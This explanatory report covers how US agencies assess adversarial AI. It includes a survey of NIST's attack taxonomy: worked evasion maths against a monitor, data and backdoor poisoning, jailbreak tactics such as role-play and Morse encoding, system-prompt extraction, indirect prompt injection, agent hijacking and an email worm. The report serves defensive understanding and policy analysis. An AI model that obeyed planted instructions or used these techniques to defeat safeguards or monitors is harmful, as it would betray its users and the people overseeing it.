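# How the United States government assesses adversarial AI: Homeland Security, the national laboratories and federal security policy

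## The agencies, the laboratories and the meaning of "adversarial AI"

United States security agencies use the term "adversarial AI" for both attacks that use artificial intelligence and attacks on AI systems. Since 2019 several parts of the government have tried to assess how serious each danger is. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has done this through its research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, and through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Department of Commerce has written standards and tested AI models, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories have provided scientists. Since June 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) has made the final decision on which models are dangerous enough at hacking to need special handling. These bodies answer to different superiors, and most cannot compel anyone outside the government to act,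 so the effect of an assessment depends heavily on who made it and on the legal form its findings take.

### Two meanings of one phrase

A town's water utility can suffer either kind of attack. Suppose a criminal group uses a language model, a program that generates text, to write a convincing email in the name of the utility's pump supplier, and an operator who believes it types a password into a false login page. AI is the attacker's tool, and the utility may own no AI. Now suppose the utility has an AI monitor that raises an alarm when sensor readings suggest a problem with the water's chemistry. An intruder who has worked out how the monitor sorts readings feeds it slightly altered numbers, and no alarm sounds while the chlorine level climbs. In this case the AI system is the target, and the intruder may have used no AI. The two attacks also require largely different defenses, since stricter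 logins would help against the email but the altered numbers would call for a second alarm that does not depend on the model.

CISA made the same distinction in December 2023 guidance, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, describes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CISA listed attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation. A monitor that misses contamination because its makers trained it on another town's water belongs in the third category. This failure falls outside adversarial AI because no adversary caused it, though an attacker who noticed the flaw could exploit it.

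Official usage is looser than this. In its *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan* (2021), DHS's Science and Technology Directorate undertook to anticipate adversaries' use of AI, that is, the danger of AI as a weapon. One heading in the plan, "Counter Adversarial Uses of Machine Learning", suggests the same danger, but the text beneath it is about corrupted training data and models that someone might steal, spoof or modify. Specialists call that narrower subject adversarial machine learning, and it has its own catalogue of attack types. Congress has added a further meaning. The bill summarized in AIP's *No Adversarial AI Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to protect the government from "foreign adversary AI", meaning AI from a rival country, whether or not anyone has attacked with it or tampered with it.

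### Risk, and how it differs from a test score

Federal guidance breaks risk into parts. The table applies them to the water utility; the details of the two cases are invented.

| Term | Meaning | AI-written phishing email | Altered input to the AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | A person, group or event that could do harm | A criminal group with a language model | An intruder who can reach the sensor feed |
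| Vulnerability | A weakness that the threat could exploit | Remote login with a password alone | A model that small changes in its input can fool |
| Likelihood | The probability that the threat can exploit the weakness | One chance in ten per year | One chance in a thousand per year |
| Impact | The size of the harm | $1 million in lost service | $100 million in illness and repairs |
| Level of risk | Likelihood and impact taken together | $100,000 per year | $100,000 per year |

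The last row multiplies likelihood by impact, which is the simplest way to combine them. Assessors with poorer data often use ranks such as low, medium and high instead. The tampered monitor has a hundred times the impact of the email, but the two risks are equal once likelihood is included. A utility with money for one repair would therefore have to choose on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to fix. Likelihood is the hardest number to get, and CISA officials told GAO that infrastructure sectors had little historical data on AI to work from.

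A risk assessment is a documented judgement about all of this for a particular sector or use. GAO's auditors used federal policy and guidance to identify six activities that a sound assessment includes. The assessors document their method, list the uses of AI in the sector, and identify the risks by threat, vulnerability, likelihood and impact. They then evaluate the level of risk, identify ways to reduce it, and match each remedy to the risk it addresses.

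A model evaluation is a much smaller exercise that tests what one AI model can do, or can be made to do. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent example. The company Scale AI and the testing center at the Commerce Department built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

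These test results are useful evidence about models and their safeguards. To assess the level of risk, an official would still have to find out how many people would try to misuse the answers, whether they could get the materials, how much they could have learned from a textbook, and how many people they might hurt. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions. Scale has no reason to play down the value of such tests, since it would gladly build more of them, but it still leaves the judgement of risk to others.

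### What each body may do

The President can direct the head of any department, and each head can direct the agencies within their own department but has little authority over other departments. The Secretary of Homeland Security, for example, can direct the Directorate and CISA, but not Energy's laboratories, Commerce's standards writers or the NSA. Congress is outside this chain of command but influences all of them through statutes, funding and audits.

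**The Directorate.** Congress created the Directorate in the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to run the department's main research and development and to coordinate its testing. An Under Secretary leads it. Under the current U.S. Code, the Secretary may issue regulations through the Under Secretary, but only about the department's own research activities. The Code also requires the department to keep its research unclassified as far as practicable. The Directorate can therefore study a danger to water utilities and publish its findings, but it cannot require a utility to act on them.

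Congress formed **CISA** in 2018 out of an older DHS office, and its director reports to the Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes it as the national coordinator for infrastructure security, overseeing partnerships with private owners in 16 sectors. Under the U.S. Code, CISA mostly coordinates, assesses risks, recommends protective measures, and gives owners technical help "upon request". It cannot tell a private company how to protect itself, except through narrow programs for particular hazards. Its power to give orders mainly covers the computers of civilian federal agencies.

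**The sector risk management agencies.** Nine federal agencies each lead on one or more of the 16 sectors. The Environmental Protection Agency leads on water, for example, and the Treasury on finance. Since January 2021 their duties under the U.S. Code have included assessing their sector's risks in coordination with CISA, recommending security measures, and supporting national assessments that DHS leads. They carry out these duties with the authority they already hold under other laws, so an agency can only advise unless it has strong regulatory powers over its sector that let it turn a finding into a requirement.

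**NIST.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. Most of it is voluntary for private organizations, but federal agencies must follow the information security standards that the Secretary of Commerce formally issues. Under the U.S. Code, DHS must keep its own directives consistent with those standards and cannot tell Commerce what to put in them. NIST also houses the Commerce testing center, which started as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center evaluates companies' models and convenes an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British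 counterpart receives. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become more directly involved, and that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

**NSA.** The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. It gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect "national security systems", the legal term for computer systems that hold classified information or are used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. DHS has no authority to direct the security of those systems. In June 2026 President Trump also assigned the NSA's director to decide how capable at hacking an AI model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

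**GAO** audits the executive branch for Congress. It can begin a study without a request, as it did with its 2024 study of AI risk assessments, which it made under the Comptroller General's own authority to evaluate government programs. Congress has also required it by law to report on the effectiveness of the sector agencies every four years for 12 years. GAO can only make recommendations, and its influence comes from publishing its findings alongside the agency's reply and leaving Congress to ask questions.

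### How Homeland Security hires a laboratory

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories include Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Almost all are federally funded research and development centers, which are privately run organizations whose government sponsor funds them and restricts their outside work. Their link with DHS dates from 2002, when Congress created DHS and moved several Energy Department programs into it, including work on chemical and biological security and an advanced computing program at Lawrence Livermore.

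Section 309 of the Homeland Security Act has governed DHS's use of the Energy Department's laboratories since then. Under the version in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security can make DHS a joint sponsor of a laboratory with Energy, sign a direct contract with the laboratory, use a "work for others" arrangement that it already offers to outside customers, or use any other lawful method. Under joint sponsorship, Energy remains the primary sponsor and its Secretary leads the work of setting up the arrangement.

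Two further terms give DHS better treatment than an ordinary customer. The laboratories may do its work "on an equal basis to other missions", whereas outside work at a laboratory commonly has lower priority and must not interfere with the sponsor's own. DHS reimburses the costs, but Energy must waive administrative and personnel charges above what it pays for comparable work itself. An Office for National Laboratories inside the Directorate coordinates these arrangements. Section 309 uses permissive language throughout. DHS "may utilize" the laboratories, and they "are authorized to accept" the work, within the resources DHS provides. The section does not oblige a laboratory to continue if DHS stops paying.

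DHS can also sponsor its own centers. Section 305, also in the U.S. Code, allows the Secretary, acting through the Under Secretary, to establish or contract with federally funded centers "to provide independent analysis of homeland security issues". These centers are independent of the department's staff and of companies with something to sell, but the department chooses the questions and pays for the work. The same is broadly true of the laboratories. Neither arrangement makes the resulting reports binding on anyone, including the department.

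### How a finding becomes an obligation

Federal policy in this area usually starts with an **executive order**, in which a president assigns work to departments and sets deadlines. One example is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gives the Treasury, CISA and the NSA joint tasks, names the officials they must consult, and sends instructions to CISA through the Secretary of Homeland Security and to the NSA through the Secretary of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline for the 30-day tasks at July 2, 2026. As is typical of executive orders, agencies must carry it out within existing law and available money, and no outsider can enforce it in court. A later president can revoke such an order with a signature,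 as happened in January 2025 to Executive Order 14110, which led to the government's first AI risk assessments of infrastructure.

A **presidential memorandum** serves much the same purpose but is less formal. It does not have to be published in the Federal Register, and a president can classify one that deals with national security. President Biden's April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure made CISA the national coordinator and confirmed which agency leads each sector. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to protect the most advanced models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries.

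CISA's strongest tool is the **binding operational directive**, which the CIO Council's *DHS Binding Operational Directive (BOD)* defines as "a compulsory direction" to executive branch agencies for protecting federal information. DHS can also issue an emergency directive when it knows of, or reasonably suspects, a substantial threat to an agency's systems. Under the U.S. Code, neither kind of directive applies to national security systems, or to Defense and intelligence systems whose compromise would cripple those agencies' missions. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, may revise or repeal a binding operational directive that departs from its policies. The Federal Register text of Order 14409 calls for binding directives, which can harden civilian agencies' computers. Such directives don't cover water utilities, and the order offers local utilities only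 better access to security tools and services.

**Voluntary guidance** is the most common product of these assessments. The best-known example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which is optional for any organization, but Congress can make such guidance binding. A December 2024 law on equipment for detecting drugs such as fentanyl requires the Directorate to follow NIST's framework in the related research, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Agreements with companies are even weaker than guidance unless someone checks compliance. In September 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under that month's safety pact, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration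 had not explained how it would monitor them, ABC News reported.

**Procurement rules** affect private companies that want to sell to the government. Congress often writes these rules into the annual defense bill. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place in that bill. The bill enacted in December 2025 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from the department's systems. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary, contractors may not use such AI in their defense work, and the Secretary can waive the ban for research, evaluations and national security testing. The law firm Freshfields notes that the ban also covers companies based in certain countries or under those countries'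 unmitigated control. Because the ban depends on who made and owns the AI, officials can apply it without testing any models.

**Export controls** have the widest reach, because they bind even companies that sell nothing to the government. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a license before they can be exported or transferred to a foreign national in the United States. A company that proceeds without a required license faces civil or criminal penalties. Commerce usually acts by general rule, but it can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export now requires a license.

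## How attacks on AI systems were catalogued, 2019 to 2025

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, traces successful attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI, misclassify their inputs. Federal agencies took up the subject several years later, first by listening to researchers and then by writing plans. NIST's catalogue dates from the same period and is still the most detailed public account of what an attacker can do to an AI system.

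### Workshops and plans, 2019 to 2022

The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) summarizes a workshop held on March 12 and 13, 2019. Vinh Nguyen of the NSA represented the sponsor, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Agenda* (2019). The National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019) describes in some detail the workshop's panel on attacks on AI systems.

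Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain explained there that an attacker can use the same mathematics as a developer. To train a model, a developer calculates how its error changes as its internal numbers change, then adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. An attacker instead calculates how the error changes as the input changes, then adjusts the input. Bo Li of the University of Illinois showed that this also works on physical objects. She played a video of a car approaching a stop sign with black and white rectangles stuck to it. The object detector labeled the sign a 45 mph speed limit sign until the car was very close.

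The panel was less encouraging about defenses. Li thought perhaps 90 percent of them would fail against an attacker who adapted to them. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon said researchers had broken many of the models accepted at one large conference in 2018 before the next one was held. His own approach was to prove that no change below a fixed size could alter the model's answer. This did not reduce accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits, but on a harder set of small photographs he could prove only about 46 percent of answers both correct and safe from such changes. Another participant, Wenke Lee, asked what would happen if attackers ignored the assumed limits, and Kolter agreed that the proof covers only the kind of attack it assumes.

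DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) has no list of attacks on AI systems and no method for ranking them. It mentions both efforts to compromise AI systems and the use of AI against the country, but its objective on countering adversaries covers only the second. The department promised to evaluate AI risks continually, report to the Secretary on current and future dangers, and study AI's effects on critical infrastructure.

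In July 2021 NIST asked the public for advice on its AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST (2021) described as responding to a direction from Congress. DHS's contribution was the same strategy, which it had written months earlier for its own use. The strategy stated DHS's goals but gave no technical advice about attacks.

The Directorate's plan of August 2021 went a little further by naming some specific attacks on AI systems. Defense Daily called it the Directorate's first strategic plan for investing in AI. Its three goals, as MeriTalk listed them, were to advance the technology for use across DHS, to help the department apply it, and to build a trained workforce. All three are mainly about using AI well. The Directorate said an implementation plan would follow, according to Biometric Update's *DHS wants AI forces working more as a department-wide team*. The Energy Department's AI office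 compiled a risk management playbook in consultation with NIST. The playbook is a reference guide that pairs the risks of AI systems with suggested remedies, and it imposes no requirements.

At a workshop in July 2022, research centers at Georgetown and Stanford asked experts from industry, universities and government whether flaws in AI fit the system for handling flaws in ordinary software. In that system, a public program gives each reported flaw an identifier, specialists score its severity, and the maker issues a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reported the findings the following April. Spring, one of the organizers, had by then moved to CISA, though the authors wrote in their own names.

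They found that the system only partly fits AI flaws. A flaw in an AI model usually comes from the interaction of its training data and its training algorithm, so developers can rarely predict it before training. Patching it may require retraining, which can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work, and may not be feasible. The flaw may also differ between copies of a model, because many organizations keep updating their models or adapt them locally. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking it or may be shielding their eyes from the sun.

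Musser and colleagues expected owners to leave flawed systems running and limit the damage. They recommended extending existing security processes to cover AI, and saw no need yet to amend the laws against hacking. They also wanted the government to offer test beds or audits as well as write standards. Most attacks so far had taken place in research settings, and the resulting uncertainty was one reason participants avoided proposing sweeping legal changes. Homeland Security's own study of adversarial AI followed in 2023.

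### NIST's taxonomy

NIST circulated a first draft of a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in October 2019 and a new draft, covering evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, in March 2023. The January 2024 edition separated predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text or images, and added prompt injection. The March 2025 edition included a section on agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions. It also gave each type of attack an identifier and replaced the category "abuse" with "misuse enablement". It was written by people from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, and the American and British government institutes for testing AI.

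Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's goal. In an availability attack, the attacker wants to stop other people from using the system. In an integrity attack, the attacker wants it to give particular wrong answers, and in a privacy attack, the attacker wants information about the model or its data. Misuse enablement applies only to generative AI and means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system, such as a refusal to give instructions for a weapon.

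They also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can only send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers study white-box attacks because they are the hardest test of a defense.

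Attackers differ in their access to a system as well as in their knowledge of it. An attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the source code, the model itself, or the inputs it receives in use, but many can only send queries. With generative AI, an attacker may control a document or web page that the model will read. The table gives invented examples of the main types of attack on the water utility from the previous section.

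| Attack | What the attacker needs | Example at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of an input, plus knowledge of the model or the ability to query it | Altered sensor readings that the AI monitor accepts as normal |
| Data poisoning | Control of some training data | False readings, fed in for months, that teach the monitor to ignore a fault |
| Model poisoning | Control of the model or of a supplier's copy | A purchased monitor that ignores contamination when one valve is open |
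| Membership inference | Queries | Finding out whether a household's records helped train a billing model |
| Model extraction | Queries | A working copy of the monitor on which to rehearse an attack |
| Direct prompting | Use of a chatbot | A customer who talks the help line's chatbot into revealing its instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control of something the model will read | A supplier's manual with hidden orders for the maintenance assistant |

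### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a finished model misclassifies it. The usual aim is to alter it as little as possible, so that nobody notices. If x is the original input, f(x) the model's answer, and δ the change, the attacker's problem is:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

The bars stand for the size of the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, t, replaces the condition with f(x + δ) = t.

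A linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is simple enough to attack by hand. Suppose a monitor takes two readings, x₁ and x₂, computes the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and sounds an alarm whenever s is above zero. Readings of (2, 2) give s = 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, so the alarm sounds.

The points where s equals zero form a straight line, and the shortest path to it is at right angles. The length of that path is the score divided by the length of the pair of weights, or 4 ÷ √(3² + 4²) = 0.8. The attacker moves the readings along this path to the line, taking 0.48 off the first and 0.64 off the second. The new readings, (1.52, 1.36), give s = 4.56 + 5.44 − 10 = 0, so the alarm does not sound.

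The best attack depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. The calculation above uses straight-line distance (ℓ₂). An attacker who wants to keep the largest change to any single reading small (ℓ∞) would subtract 4/7, or about 0.57, from both readings. An attacker who can reach only one sensor would subtract 1 from the second reading. With more inputs, smaller changes can be enough. If a monitor had 1,000 readings, each with a weight of 1 or −1, changing every reading by 0.004 would cancel a score of 4. An image has thousands of pixel values, which helps explain why changes too faint for a person to see can alter its label.

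A neural network has a curved boundary, so this shortcut does not work and the attacker has to search. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here L is the model's error on the correct answer, ∇ₓL is the rate at which that error changes with each input, and ε is the size of the step. The method uses only the sign of each rate, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the error. On the two-reading monitor, a step of 4/7 gives the ℓ∞ attack above. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

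Attackers who can't see inside the model can estimate these slopes by sending it queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Attackers can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try the same attack on the real target. This often succeeds, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries.

Defenses against altered inputs have a poor record. Two researchers got past ten methods for detecting such inputs, and a later team defeated 13 published defenses by adapting its attack to each. Three approaches have held up better. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks and train the model to answer them correctly, which takes more computing time and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's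 most common answer. For some inputs, it can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. Formal verification proves similar guarantees by analyzing the network itself, but it does not yet scale to large models.

### Poisoning

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The crudest kind makes the model worse at everything, which its owner can usually detect by monitoring its accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only for a few chosen inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal it.

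Backdoor poisoning alters training data so that a trigger in the input causes the model to make an error. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and gave them all the same false label. The model learned to apply that label to any image with the patch. "Clean-label" attacks don't require control of the labels. The attacker makes subtle changes to training examples that are correctly labeled. This is realistic for virus scanners, for instance, because anyone can submit a file to a shared database but someone else decides whether it is malicious.

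One case in the catalogue resembles the water utility's. Systems that detect attacks on industrial equipment often retrain on recent operating data, because a plant's normal behavior drifts over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so the detector learns to treat them as normal and does not react when the real attack comes.

Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker must get into the training process, but it has happened to systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after Twitter users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to confuse Gmail's spam filter. Attackers have also submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family of programs.

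Generative AI offers a larger target because its developers collect text from all over the web. Some published training sets contain only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. If the publisher supplies a digital fingerprint of each original page, developers can discard any page that has changed. A backdoor is much harder to find once it is inside a model. Researchers have shown that some backdoors survive later fine-tuning and safety training. Other researchers have described backdoors that are undetectable in theory, though nobody has yet shown these to be practical. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against models poisoned by a supplier "a critical open problem".

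### Privacy attacks

Models retain some information about their training data, which an attacker can extract with queries. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in that data. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it has seen, so in one of the most widely used methods, the attacker measures the error on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the error is below the average for training examples.

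Other privacy attacks reconstruct training data, estimate facts about the data as a whole, or copy the model. Attackers generally can't make an exact copy, but they can build a model that gives similar answers. They can then use it to mount white-box attacks on the original, so even an owner with no secrets to protect has a reason to prevent copying.

The best-understood protection is differential privacy, which adds measured noise during training. In its basic form, it guarantees that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker learns almost nothing about the individual. Small values reduce accuracy, so developers often choose large ones. The 2020 census used 19.61, which would put the factor above 300 million. The formal guarantee is then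 very weak, but the actual protection may be much better, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing it with real attacks. Differential privacy also protects only the training data and does not prevent someone from copying the model.

### Prompt injection

Language models have a weakness that older AI systems lack. They receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands, so anyone who can add text to the stream can try to give the model commands.

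In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker. The best-known form is the jailbreak, which gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks set the model's goals against each other, for example by telling it to begin its answer with "Sure" or to play a character without rules. Others put the request in a form that the model can understand but that looks unlike anything in its safety training, such as Morse code or a rare language. Attackers can also automate this by having one model write jailbreaks and another judge the results. Similar methods extract hidden information. In some tests, researchers used a small set of fixed questions to recover more than 60 percent of the developers' secret instructions.

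In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file for the model to read, rather than entering them directly. The victim is often the user. Researchers have used this method to make chatbots give false summaries, hide sources, and send users' private data to an outside address. They have also described an email worm, a message containing instructions that would make an AI assistant forward it to everyone in the user's address book.

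Attacks on agents can do more harm because agents can run code and use other tools. An agent that reads a document containing an attacker's instructions may carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or do both. This is called agent hijacking, and the Commerce Department's testing center has published a test of it.

As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged leading models still highly vulnerable to direct attacks and found no complete protection against indirect ones. Developers can train models to rank instructions by source, or use a second model to screen inputs and outputs, but text that works against the first model may also work against the second. It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do. The utility's maintenance assistant, for example, could read manuals from outside suppliers but have no connection to the pumps.

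### Why the defenses fall short

Most defenses against these attacks have been shown to work only against the attacks researchers tried, and a better attack may defeat them. The machine learning methods in wide use have no general security proofs, and some theoretical results suggest that they are hard to secure. One result is that detecting altered inputs is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Another is that if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, there is a prompt that will trigger that behavior, even if training has made it rare.

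This second result does not establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt, so it is less bleak than it sounds. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue for testing models before release. They say testing cannot find every weakness, but it can help developers fix enough of them to make an attack more trouble than it is worth. They advise organizations with a lot at stake not to rely on testing alone.

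Defenses also tend to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and may lead it to treat some groups less fairly. There is no formula for how much accuracy to give up, and a hospital and the operator of a spam filter would reasonably choose differently. Defenses are hard to compare because researchers test them under different assumptions and seldom try hard enough to break their own.

### From a list of attacks to a level of risk

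An assessor can use this catalogue to identify weaknesses to look for and the access an attacker would need. It deliberately omits the likelihood of each attack and most information about impact. Vassilev and colleagues write that they chose to leave aside how organizations should make decisions in light of the attacks, and they do not recommend how much risk is acceptable. They count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024, but this count measures researchers' interest, and an attack can be studied in hundreds of papers without ever happening outside a laboratory.

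The catalogued real-world cases suggest that attackers often prefer simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, which several states used for unemployment claims. People wore masks, held up pictures of others, or used deepfakes. Federal prosecutors said that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licenses past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimization methods common in the research literature.

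*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue more broadly that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder who has broken into the utility's network can replace the model file, slow the computer down, or flood the operators with false alarms until they stop paying attention, all without computing a clever change to the sensor readings. Smith and Ingram both work at the Sandia national laboratory, though their paper carries the usual notice that its opinions are not necessarily the government's.

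Several of the catalogued examples are attacks on the supply chain. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models used a common file format that can run hidden code as soon as someone opens the file, and similar models were still turning up a year later. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a harmful package to a public software index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit. The standard installer gave priority to the public index, so it fetched the attacker's version, which collected user names and files and sent them out. Even an up-to-date system may be unsafe. Keras, another toolkit, added a protection against hidden code in models but, for compatibility, still loaded older model files without it.

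NIST's catalogue leaves most of this out because NIST treats attacks on the surrounding computers as conventional cybersecurity. A utility that relied only on the catalogue could spend its money on adversarial training and then install a model with malware in it. Smith and Ingram are persuasive on this point, and they are probably right that assessors should check the ordinary weaknesses first.

Smith and Ingram's comparison is weaker as a general claim because it assumes that the attacker already has access to the system, and getting in is often the hard part. An attacker can stick rectangles on a stop sign without breaking into any computer. Prompt injection also needs no mathematics and often no break-in, just a document that the model will read. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw of this sort in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked users' data. The paper they cite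 for the comparison, by Apruzzese and colleagues, is also NIST's source for the phishing case, and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco is an author of both that paper and the catalogue. The cropped and blurred images in the phishing case still count as evasion under NIST's definition. The case shows that attackers skip the calculations, but not that they attack the computers around the model instead of the model itself.

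Neither work has enough data to show which kind of attack is more common. The count of 100 malicious models doesn't include how many organizations downloaded them or what harm followed, and the count of 80,000 attempts to fool a face check doesn't include how many succeeded. Those numbers would have to come from the organizations that run AI systems, and participants in the 2022 workshop had already urged them to share what they knew.

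## The Homeland Security study and the Oak Ridge center, 2023

An agency without incident data can ask experts what they expect or test attacks on AI systems in a laboratory. The Science and Technology Directorate organized a large meeting of experts in June 2023. Three months later, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened a center for this kind of testing and named the Directorate as a partner.

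### Kusnezov's warnings

Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* (2023) reports that Dimitri Kusnezov, the Under Secretary who led the Directorate, said at an April panel that DHS needed to know more about "the adversarial side of AI". He was particularly concerned about water and power systems, because he expected their parts to communicate increasingly through embedded code that nobody would notice, giving attackers new targets. He wanted technical standards in place before that happened, and he questioned whether existing risk models still suited the problem.

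That month Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas created a DHS task force on AI, chaired by Kusnezov and Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer. By the autumn Kusnezov was talking more about AI as a weapon. According to MeriTalk, he told an audience in Washington that an immigration officer might interview an applicant on video without knowing whether the person was real. He also said an automated voice might call 911, claim to be hiding from a gunman in an elementary school, and answer the dispatcher's questions in real time. He presented these as possibilities and gave no count of actual cases.

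### The workshop and the study

The Directorate held its workshop, "Risk and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial AI Threats", in mid-June 2023, with Oak Ridge and the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute as co-organizers. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation has run the institute, a federally funded research center, for DHS since 2009, according to HSToday's *DHS S&T Renews Research and Development Contract with MITRE*. More than 80 experts came from the federal government, research organizations, the European Union and Japan, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Workshops Convene on Complex Homeland Security Challenges* (2023). They discussed the opportunities and threats that adversarial AI might bring as it developed.

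The Directorate's study, "Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats", has almost the same title as the workshop. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* describes it as introducing the main concepts and exploring future threats, risks and remedies. Its purpose was to help DHS develop a "risk-informed approach" to the problem. This account is based on these descriptions by CISA and Pacific Northwest, not on the study itself. Neither description includes a finding, a ranking of threats or an estimate of likelihood.

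### What a room of experts can establish

Expert elicitation means collecting specialists' judgements where data is missing, and a workshop is an informal version of it. It works well for listing threats because a specialist in face recognition and an engineer from a power company know about different weaknesses, and a threat can go on the list even if only one of them thinks of it. The method is especially useful for a new technology, because records of past incidents describe attacks on older systems.

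Experts are much less reliable on likelihood. Averaging many opinions cancels out errors only if the errors are independent, and people in the same field read the same papers and remember the same incidents. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 80 experts and a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, this comes to 80 ÷ 24.7, or about three. Inviting another 80 would barely change the result.

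The selection of experts also matters, because many people who know about adversarial AI study it for a living and may reasonably think it more serious than outsiders do. Ryan Eddy, who directs Pacific Northwest's homeland security programs, welcomed the June meetings partly as a chance to explore how the laboratories' research could inform future "strategy and investments". His laboratory stood to receive some of those investments. This financial interest doesn't justify dismissing what its scientists said, but it makes evidence from elsewhere more important.

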